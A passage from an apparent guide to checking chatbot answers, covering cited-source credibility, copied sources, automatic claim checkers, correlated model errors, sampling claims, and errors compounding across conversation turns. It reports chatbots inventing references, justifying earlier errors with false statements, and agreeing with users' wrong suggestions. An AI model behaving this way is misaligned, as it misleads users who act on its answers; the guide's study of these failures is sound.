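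The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds to find out more about the group. Historians took 88 seconds, and nine of the students never left. Seven historians commented on the article's references, which most of them took as a sign of quality. Six of the ten references led to academic journals, but this was not evidence about the group's agenda. A reader can make the same mistake by trusting a chatbot's answer because it ends with links to respectable sources.

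The second task used minimumwage.com, a site that argues against raising wages. It describes itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. In the third task, participants had to find out who paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job protection in California.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
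|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgment of minimumwage.com, before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it, for those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Quality of the answer about the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to answer it | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

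The students finished the lawsuit task fastest, but many relied on partisan sites. The fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking any, and usually confirmed the name with a second source.

These differences are large, but the groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like fact-checkers. Two of the three tasks used sites that looked more neutral than they were, the kind of site where lateral reading helps most. The fact-checkers also knew more about news outlets, so their method may not explain the whole gap.

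Trials in schools give better evidence that the method itself helps. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a randomised trial with about 500 American high school students. After six 50-minute lessons, students scored twice as high as before on a test of spotting dubious websites, though they still earned only half the possible points. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 316 of the 2,278 students in a Canadian course with 287 students in control classes and found that the course increased lateral reading (*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*). Both courses dealt with ordinary web content, so it is uncertain how much they would help someone reading a chatbot's answer.

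### How credible the cited sources are

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined the sources that chatbots choose. They collected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put every claim to each chatbot in six ways, half written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim and half as if by one who already believed it.

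The researchers scored the cited websites mainly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that assesses the reliability of news outlets, and left out unrated sites. A model then checked individual claims in the answers against the cited pages.

| Chatbot | User | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Claims that the cited pages support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Checker | 75.1% | 1.8% | 83.2% |
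| GPT-4o | Believer | 75.2% | 2.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | Checker | 72.8% | 1.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | Believer | 69.9% | 2.2% | 84.8% |
| Perplexity | Checker | 86.3% | 0.8% | 86.1% |
| Perplexity | Believer | 86.3% | 0.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | Checker | 81.1% | 1.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen Chat | Believer | 78.9% | 1.1% | 74.6% |

The user's attitude made little difference, and the margins of error for the two kinds of user overlap in every case. A false assumption in the question hardly changed which websites the chatbots cited here, but it can still make the answer worse, as the tests on altered news details showed.

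Even if few of a chatbot's sources are unreliable, many of its conversations can include one. About 2% of GPT-5's sources had low credibility, but it cited an average of 20 per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited an average of six, and 3.5% of its conversations included a disinformation site. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sites, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the factual claims in the answer.

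The war in Ukraine was one of the worst topics. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources rose to 4.6%, and across all the chatbots about 130 citations led to disinformation sites, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. When GPT-5 switched on its reasoning mode, 86% of the sources it cited were credible, compared with 70% without it. But it did so in only 58 of 600 conversations, and the questions that triggered the mode may have differed from the rest.

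Vykopal and colleagues also calculated the share of claims that had support from credible pages alone, which ranged from 72% for Qwen Chat to 81% for Perplexity. These figures need some caution because, on health, Qwen Chat scored higher for credible pages alone than for all pages, which could not happen if both scores were shares of the same claims.

The tests took place in English in the second half of 2025 and did not measure whether the answers were true. Fact-checkers had already examined the claims, and the two GPT models cited a fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations, but a chatbot asked about a new rumour would have no fact-check to cite.

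### How weak sources get into an answer

NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NewsGuard's audit, 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods about Taiwan 35% of the time, compared with 20% for falsehoods about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. The audit used only five claims of each kind, so the choice of claims may explain part of the difference.

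The language of the question can have a similar effect. The chatbot from the French company Mistral found "no credible, widely reported evidence" for the petition when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Asking again in another language is therefore a useful check on foreign news.

Some weak pages are planted deliberately. The false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, which Meta AI attributed to *Le Point*, came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media then spread it. Searching the magazine's website for the story is a quick way to catch this kind of fake.

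Chatbots also often link to a copy or retelling of a source instead of the original. Caulfield notes that when they cite research findings, the link commonly goes to a page about the study, so it can take two clicks to reach the paper. News sites reprint each other's articles, and a reprint may lack a correction the original publisher added later.

### Four links with one origin

When pages copy from each other, a long row of links can rest on a single report. Suppose a chatbot writes that 62% of British cat owners would take a pay cut to work from home, and gives four links. In this made-up example, tracing the links produces the following:

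| Link | Where the page got the figure |
|---|---|
| National newspaper | A pet insurer's press release |
| Local news site | The newspaper's article, reprinted |
| Blog for managers | The newspaper's article |
| Page of pet statistics | The blog for managers |

All four pages support the claim, but the figure comes only from the press release, which describes an online poll of 300 of the insurer's own customers. The other pages, including the one from a reputable newspaper, add no evidence, and the poll is a poor guide to British cat owners in general.

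Suppose four journalists independently investigate a false figure, and each has a one in five chance of wrongly confirming it. The chance that all four confirm it is 1 in 625 (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). If only one investigates and the other three copy the result, the chance is one in five. Real cases often fall between these two, because journalists who do their own reporting may still rely on the same expert.

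Identical sentences, quotations or unusual numbers on different pages are signs of copying. Phrases such as "according to" usually point towards the original source. If a page names no source, searching for one of its distinctive sentences in quotation marks may turn up an earlier version. Links that lead back to the same origin count as one source.

Copying is harder to spot when the wording changes. For the petition claim, Mistral's chatbot cited Xinhua, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Copilot cited AmigoNews. Anyone comparing the three answers would have seen a Chinese, a Russian and an apparently independent English-language source agree. Sputnik reported that more than a third of the population had signed, which is the same eight million people out of about 23 million. Agreement between chatbots is weak confirmation because they may all have retrieved versions of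 one story.

### Asking the chatbot to look again

A chatbot can do some of this tracing itself. In the NPR and NewsGuard test, ChatGPT answered that the petition figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Caulfield, who often starts with a chatbot, told NPR that he appreciates this. Chatbots can also search in several languages, and one found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

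Caulfield's project page sums up his new routine as "get it in, track it down, follow up". The user enters the claim, traces the important sources, and asks a further question about the evidence. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* demonstrates the follow-up with a social media post that blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. AI Mode's first answer largely restated the post. Caulfield then asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?" The second answer included the company's side, with the claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over 36 weeks. Asking for the evidence straight away worked less well, because AI Mode missed the context and took it as a question about where to go bowling.

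Caulfield writes that in more than a thousand tests, almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average. The result is promising but hard to assess, because he gives no figures and graded the answers with a program he had built. He did the tests while working with Google on a course about AI Mode.

The wording of the follow-up matters. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (Willison, 2025) describes a photograph that supposedly shows a woman called Shirley Slade. AI Mode usually recognised the caption as false but sometimes accepted it. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against, AI Mode concluded that the photo was not genuine. Asking "Are you sure?", which gives the chatbot nothing specific to look for, did badly in a small test that Caulfield reported in *The End(s) of Argument* in September 2025.

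A second look doesn't help if no reliable page exists, and the new answer can also be based on weak sources. Many of the links in the bowling answer went to Reddit, a discussion site, and Caulfield advises tracing the $60,000 figure before relying on it.

### Giving the chatbot better evidence

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how models perform when someone else selects the evidence. In this Stanford-led experiment, mentioned earlier, PolitiFact summaries raised the best score to 0.90. The researchers asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of thousands of political claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored each model by combining precision and recall for each rating and averaging the six results.

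Without search or summaries, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. A model got no credit for choosing "Mostly true" when PolitiFact had chosen "Half true", so these scores don't mean that the models confused truth and falsehood most of the time. Reasoning modes added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o, but Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. Giving GPT-4o the summaries as well as search added another 0.16.

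DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their reasoning. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the models received six summaries per claim, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. GPT-4o could sometimes do the same with web search, since it cited PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

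The high scores therefore show that a chatbot can match a claim to an existing fact-check and report the result. They show much less about how well it weighs raw evidence or handles a claim that no fact-checker has examined. Someone who asks a chatbot about a political claim should look for a fact-check among the links and read it directly. If there isn't one, they will have to find better coverage or trace the claim to its origin.

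## Checking a long answer with software and samples

A deep research report can easily contain a hundred claims. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten chatbot answers against the research papers they cited. This took around ten hours, or two and a half to five minutes per claim, depending on whether that is the students' combined time or the time each spent. At that pace, checking a hundred claims takes four to eight hours, so most readers will have to use software or check only some of the claims by hand.

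### How a claim checker works

An automatic claim checker follows roughly the same steps as a careful reader. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. The program searches for evidence on each claim and selects passages that look relevant, and a model then decides whether those passages support the claim.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this method using short chatbot-written biographies of 183 people. Biographies suited the purpose because facts about a person's life are specific and rarely a matter of opinion, and Wikipedia could serve as the only source of evidence. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the chatbot, and paying people to check one cost about $4. Each biography's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. The 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58%.

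The automated version found passages in Wikipedia and asked a model whether each fact was true or false. At its best, it came within two percentage points of the human score. A total can be this close even when many verdicts are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A checker that passes five unsupported facts and rejects five supported ones gets the total right with ten wrong verdicts. Even tossing a coin for every fact would have given ChatGPT a score of 50%, only eight points off. Min and colleagues found that the model that was better at judging single facts was often worse at estimating the total, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so they didn't cancel out. An accurate total is enough for comparing chatbots, but a reader needs the individual verdicts to be right.

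SAFE, a checker from 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model writes a search query for the claim, reads the results, writes another query, and gives its verdict after five searches. Its main weakness is that it reads only snippets, the few lines of text under each search result. One claim in their test concerned leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that could affect a rare kind of decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the cited article was a general review of leptoquarks, although the article's full text contained the supporting passage.

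The automated judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard checks each claim against the text of the documents it finds. A planning model runs up to five rounds of searches per claim and stops when it has enough evidence. In each round, it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. The program cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. A model gives one verdict on whether the source exists as cited and another on whether it supports the claim. If it can't reach a verdict, the claim goes to another model that can search the web.

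This judge extracts only claims that come with a citation, so it doesn't catch uncited false claims. It can also miss a condition outside the 1,500 words it kept.

Exact quotations make part of the checking easier. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. A program looked for each quotation in the source, and a model then judged whether the quotations supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. Readers can do something similar by asking the chatbot for the exact sentence behind each claim and searching the page for it. The search is necessary because the models in the study sometimes altered the wording despite the instruction.

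### How well the checkers agree with people

Fan and colleagues compared three automatic checkers with the labels that the two students agreed on:

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
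| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge's 97.0% doesn't mean that it checked references better than a person would. The 93.5% compares two individuals, who sometimes disagreed because one had overlooked a detail. The agreed labels contain fewer such slips, so they are easier to match. On content, the judge did worse than the students did with each other. With only about 120 claims, the margin of error is around six points either way, so the test can't show that the judge is more accurate than the OpenAI model. The judge does cost about a third as much. The searches for ten answers cost about $0.11, and the rest of the money went to the model that gave the verdicts.

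In a separate check on legal claims, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of its verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. The reviewer was asked whether each decision was right, and knowing the judge's verdict may have encouraged agreement.

Some of the judge's mistakes were harmless, such as rejecting a reference because the answer gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. Others matter more. It accepted a general rule about puns that the court had never stated in a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri". The two students also disagreed mostly over how strictly to read. One wanted the claim's exact terms in the source, and the other accepted the same idea in different words. A checker can't be expected to agree with everyone on cases like these.

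Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a checker for medical answers that compares each statement with the sources the chatbot gave. GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with the consensus of a group of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. Here too, the comparison favors the software, because a consensus is easier to match than an individual. The researchers then used the system on more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, far more than physicians could have reviewed.

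Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a newer study by Shin and colleagues, in which three models with web search on wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics. The reviews contained 8,050 references. There were problems with 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were completely made-up references. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number was valid but led to a different article.

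The team also tried an automatic checker on 270 references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. This is much better than 88%, but the task is easier, because a program can detect a reference failure, such as a number that leads to the wrong article, by comparing the citation with a database record. The result is weak evidence of how well the checker would judge a paper's content.

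A check that counts only contradictions misses claims that the cited source doesn't mention. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them and flagged only 1.0% as contradicted, a figure that excludes claims the abstracts didn't mention. In Google's AI Overviews, such unmentioned claims were more than twice as common as contradicted ones.

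### What a flag is worth

Suppose an answer contains 100 claims and 11 of them are unsupported, the rate that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews. Suppose also that a checker is right 88% of the time, both on supported and on unsupported claims. On average, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 9.7 | 1.3 | 11 |
| Supported claims | 10.7 | 78.3 | 89 |
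| All claims | 20.4 | 79.6 | 100 |

The checker flags about 20 claims and misses one or two unsupported ones. Half of the flagged claims are supported, so deleting them all would be a mistake. A reader who checks the 20 by hand will find nearly all the unsupported claims in one to two hours, instead of the four to eight it would take to check every claim.

A flag is less likely to be right when fewer of the answer's claims are unsupported. If 30 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag about 35, and three-quarters of those flags would be right. If only one claim were unsupported, it would flag about 13, and at least 12 of those would be false alarms. The problem is worst in very large collections. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of invented references, says in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) that even a tiny false-alarm rate would have produced masses of wrong warnings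 among more than 97 million references. A rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 97,000 false alarms. His team therefore had independent human reviewers check the results.

The checker may also not be equally good at judging supported and unsupported claims, because Fan and colleagues' 87.9% accuracy figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. A checker that caught only 60% of unsupported claims but was right about 91.5% of supported ones would also be right 88% of the time overall. It would flag about 14 claims and miss four or five bad ones. Overall accuracy can therefore hide how many errors a checker misses, which is useful to know before relying on it.

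### Asking a second chatbot

Few readers have a claim checker, but anyone can paste an answer into another chatbot and ask whether it is right. Its approval is worth little if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this in a formula. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other a share p₂, then

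share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. For models that accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
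| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 5% | 0% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the written verdicts of 15 open models. At that correlation, a second model would miss more than 40% of the better model's errors.

In the worst case the researchers reported, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The researchers paired each false claim with a true opposite, so half of all the claims were false. Most chatbot answers contain a smaller share of false claims, so the figure would be lower for them.

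Choosing a second model from a different developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the internal activity. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The second model's accuracy therefore seems to matter at least as much as who developed it.

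Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was larger when both models were more accurate, even if different companies had made them. These are older models, but the pattern gives no reason to expect newer models' mistakes to be more independent.

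Adding more chatbots doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The exact figure may not apply to checking facts, which is a different task.

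Disagreement between chatbots is more useful than agreement, because when two contradict each other, at least one is wrong and the reader knows which claim to check. A reader can also test a single chatbot for contradictions by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. For example, Gorbett and colleagues paired the statement that 61 is smaller than 72 with the statement that it is larger. A model that accepts both is wrong about one, so neither answer can be relied on. Passing this test proves little, though, since a model can consistently reject the true statement and accept the false one.

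The best way to improve a second chatbot's check of an answer is to give it the text of the source along with the claim, and ask which sentence supports the claim. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the facts in its own biographies from memory, it accepted 90% of them, although people found that Wikipedia supported only 58%. When given passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT accepted 65%. Today's models know more, but supplying the source still helps. Asking the chatbot that wrote the answer is a poor substitute for asking a second one. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that work on a citation checker called CiteAudit showed commercial models are bad at catching their own reference errors.

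### Checking a random sample

A reader can also check a few claims by hand and use the result to decide how far to trust the others. These claims have to be chosen at random, for instance by numbering all the claims and using a random number generator. Checking the first few claims is easier but overstates the answer's accuracy. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of an answer were less accurate than those near the beginning.

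Small samples miss a lot. Suppose 3 of an answer's 30 claims are false and the reader checks five. The chance that all five are true is

27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26 ≈ 0.57

so the reader finds an error only about 43% of the time. Ten checks would find at least one 72% of the time, and 15 would do so 89% of the time. Five clean checks are therefore weak evidence that the whole answer is sound.

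If a random sample of claims from a long report all check out, the sample size limits how high the report's error rate could plausibly be. If 14% of the claims were false, 20 random checks would all come out clean about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty clean checks therefore rule out error rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, but they don't rule out 10%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean checks, so it takes about 60 to bring it down to 5% and about 300 to reach 1%.

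The limit is lower if the sample covers most of the answer. If 20 of an answer's 30 claims are checked and no errors are found, the reader can conclude with the same level of confidence that at most two of the remaining ten are false.

If a check fails, the sample still gives only a rough error rate. One false claim in a sample of five is consistent with anywhere from under 1% to about 70% of the report's claims being false. Unsupported claims in AI Overviews tended to cluster, so when one claim fails, others from the same source or the same part of the report are worth checking too.

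### Which claims to check first

Random checks treat every claim as equally important, which is right for estimating an error rate but wasteful for someone about to act on the answer. That person should start with claims that are both likely to be wrong and costly if they are. Multiplying the two gives a rough order. Here are some claims from a made-up report on a home heating grant, with guesses for a household that plans to apply:

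| Claim | Chance of error | Cost if wrong | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications close on 14 March | 15% | £5,000 | £750 |
| The grant covers 40% of the installation | 15% | £2,000 | £300 |
| Heat pumps run on electricity | 0.1% | £5,000 | £5 |
| A named official called the scheme "a triumph" | 30% | £10 | £3 |

The quotation is the claim most likely to be wrong, but this household would check it last. A journalist who wanted to print it would check it first. Rough estimates are enough, because the deadline would still come first if its chance of error were half as high. If some claims take much longer to check than others, dividing each claim's score by the time it takes to check gives a better order.

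Names, dates and other figures are likely places for errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search engine Perplexity, and in a third of them a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted a specific word or number. Perplexity called one baseball player Pitcher of the Week "Pitcher of the Year", and gave 2023 instead of 2020 as the year a fighter became an American citizen. Errors are even more likely on obscure subjects. Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people and 16% of those about the least known. These systems are old, but Fan and colleagues found that newer models also have trouble with obscure facts.

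A citation is not a good reason to skip checking a claim. In the Perplexity biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had a citation.

A claim that could cause harm if wrong can look like a routine detail. Stanford HAI describes an answer from GPT-4 with web search that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reader who checked only the main argument would have missed the dose, the one number somebody might act on.

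The checks should cover the final text. Topaz told 林 that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and took care to verify every reference, because he knew chatbots invent them. A journal editor still found a fake one that the chatbot had added.

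## How errors carry forward in a long conversation

During a conversation, an error in one of the chatbot's replies can carry into the next. Later replies may then be wrong even when the chatbot would have answered the same questions correctly if asked separately.

### How a false statement becomes a premise

The chatbot's earlier replies stay in the context, where nothing marks whether the model guessed a date or copied it from an official page. Its next reply tends to agree with that date, even if it was a guess.

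In the first message of a made-up conversation about the home heating grant from the previous section, the user asks for the closing date and mentions that the house is a listed building. The official page gives the date as 14 March.

| Turn | What happens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot gives the closing date as 14 April | New error |
| 2 | The user wants a summary of the scheme, and the summary includes 14 April | Repetition |
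| 3 | The user asks when to have the survey, which must take place two weeks before the application. The chatbot works out 31 March | Inference from a false premise |
| 4 | The user has heard that applications close in March. The chatbot explains that this was the date before an extension | Justification of an earlier error |
| 5 | The user misremembers the date as 30 April, and the chatbot plans around it | Agreement with the user's mistake |
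| 6 | The user asks for a checklist, which leaves out the consent a listed building needs | Loss of early information |

Some of these errors are much harder to find than others. Searching the conversation for "14 April" would turn up the repetition but not the survey date, which was calculated correctly from a wrong date. The invented extension does the most damage because it explains away the one remark that could have exposed the error. In the last turn, by contrast, a correct detail from the first message has failed to carry forward.

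### What carrying forward does to the error rate

Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of introducing a new error. Ten replies then contain no error with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so 40% of such conversations contain at least one. That figure doesn't depend on whether errors spread, but the number of wrong replies does. If every error stays in its own turn, an average of half a reply is wrong (10 × 0.05). If each error spoils every later turn, a reply is right only when no error has occurred so far, and

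average number of wrong replies = (1 − 0.95) + (1 − 0.95²) + … + (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 2.4

Real conversations probably fall somewhere between. If a wrong reply spoils the next one with probability *c*, then

chance that a reply is wrong = 0.05 + 0.95 × *c* × (chance that the previous reply was wrong)

| Chance that a wrong reply spoils the next (*c*) | Wrong replies out of ten, on average | Chance that the tenth reply is wrong |
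|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 6% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 19% |
| 100% | 2.4 | 40% |

Carrying errors forward occasionally adds little risk, but doing so persistently makes the tenth reply eight times as likely to be wrong. Users often act on the last reply, and they may not check it if the previous nine looked good and increased their trust.

Checks are also most useful early in a conversation. When every error persists, preventing errors in the first reply reduces the number of wrong replies by an average of 0.40, while preventing new errors in the tenth reduces it by 0.03. Early facts that later replies will depend on, such as dates, names and definitions, are therefore worth checking before the conversation continues.

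### Factual errors from turn to turn

In HalluHard, the test with three-turn conversations and compulsory citations, Fan and colleagues found that the share of failed claims rose with each turn in law, research and medicine. They believe the models build on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong references often came back. Among seven models working without web search, between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode) of the wrong references in first replies to research questions reappeared later. GPT-5.2 still gave fewer wrong references in its first replies (166, of which it repeated 34) than DeepSeek-Reasoner (433, of which it repeated 16).

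Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references, or about 7%, appeared again later in the conversation. That much repetition doesn't obviously explain the rising error rates. The models could also have made new errors by reasoning from earlier ones, which a count of repeated references would miss. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model that wrote them was told to be specific. Asking the same follow-up questions in new conversations would separate these explanations.

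In HalluHard's programming conversations, the rate of invented packages and functions fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations started with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer chances to invent things. But code can break without containing an invented package or function. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports a test of six models on 542 tasks over eight turns, with new requirements along the way. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

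*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) took 150 real chats from a public collection of ChatGPT logs and had GPT-5.2 write new replies to the users' messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked for replies that earlier ones had distorted. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), in 39% of the conversations. In 27 replies (just under 4%), GPT-5.2 had repeated a false fact from an earlier reply or treated it as true. More often, it had carried over old code or stuck to an earlier task after the user had asked for something else. For example, one user asked for a program using one method of analysis and later requested a different method, but the new program contained a setting that belonged only to the first method.

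The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 cases in the three main categories disappeared, so the length of the context is an unlikely cause. This isn't very surprising, since a false fact can hardly carry over once someone has deleted it, but it does suggest that GPT-5.2 wouldn't have produced the same errors unprompted. A model evidently treats any text in the place of its earlier replies as its own. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although the researchers had inserted that text. Most of the original replies weren't GPT-5.2's own either, since they came from the logs.

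Web search doesn't necessarily stop errors from carrying forward. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares search-augmented systems on questions whose clues arrive either all at once or one turn at a time. Answer quality fell in many of the systems when the clues arrived gradually, for two reasons. Some systems no longer found the right documents. Others found them over the course of the conversation but didn't combine them into a correct answer. Good sources in the list of links therefore rule out only the first kind of failure.

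### Agreeing with the user

The user's own messages are part of the context too. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. They presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once, so a model had to stick with a correct answer, or keep declining, as wrong suggestions arrived. Performance fell by an average of up to 30%, and by as much as 65% for some models.

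They also looked at models that had first declined to answer. When then given a suggested answer, these models switched to it up to 50% of the time, and about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. So if a chatbot says it doesn't know and then agrees with the user's guess, its agreement doesn't show whether the guess is right. This is another reason to keep doubtful details out of a question, and to ask "When do applications close?" instead of "They close on 30 April, don't they?"

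### Defending an earlier answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models often began with the wrong answer and then supported it with false statements, such as factors the number doesn't have. When the researchers put those statements to the same models separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had made claims they could have identified as false, apparently because their first word had already committed them to an answer.

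In that study, the error grew within a single reply. Many current models reason before they answer, which should make this less common, but their earlier replies remain in the context when the user asks the next question.

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "contextual inertia", a model's tendency to follow its previous reasoning after new information has made it obsolete. They used two kinds of conversation, mostly about arithmetic problems. In one, the user supplied the facts of a problem bit by bit. In the other, the user began with wrong figures and then corrected them one at a time.

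GPT-4o usually found that each final reply strongly resembled the one before it. The resemblance was about as strong when the earlier replies had led to a wrong result as when they had led to a right one, so the models were not selectively keeping good work. GPT-4o attributed between 70% and 90% of the failures to earlier replies that either contained an error or were correct but became misleading once new facts arrived. It attributed the rest to new mistakes in the last turn.

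The 70% to 90% range describes arithmetic and similar tasks, so it doesn't mean that the same share of false facts in long conversations comes from earlier replies. The researchers included only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the facts at once, which removed many cases where it would have failed anyway. Another model assigned the causes afterward, which is a matter of judgment even for a person.

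Chen's team used the models' better performance on complete questions to train them. They collected conversations in which a model did worse than it would have done with all the facts in one message, had it write several alternative final replies, and rewarded each one as follows:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus *α* × fit

Here *fit* is the average probability, per piece of text, that the original model would have assigned to the reply if it had been given all the facts at once. The weight *α* is small enough that a correct reply still gets a higher reward than an incorrect one. The training makes the model more likely to write what it would have written without the misleading history.

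The method worked well on small open models. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 77% to 90% when facts arrived in pieces and from 81% to 90% when the user corrected the facts. Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 47% to 65% and from 59% to 64%. The models trained only on arithmetic but also improved at programming. Chen and colleagues did not test the large models behind commercial chatbots, and users can't apply the method themselves.

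### Questions that arrive in pieces

In the best-known experiment on long conversations, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) also split up the instructions given to models, dividing 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one instruction, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting, which comes last, will answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

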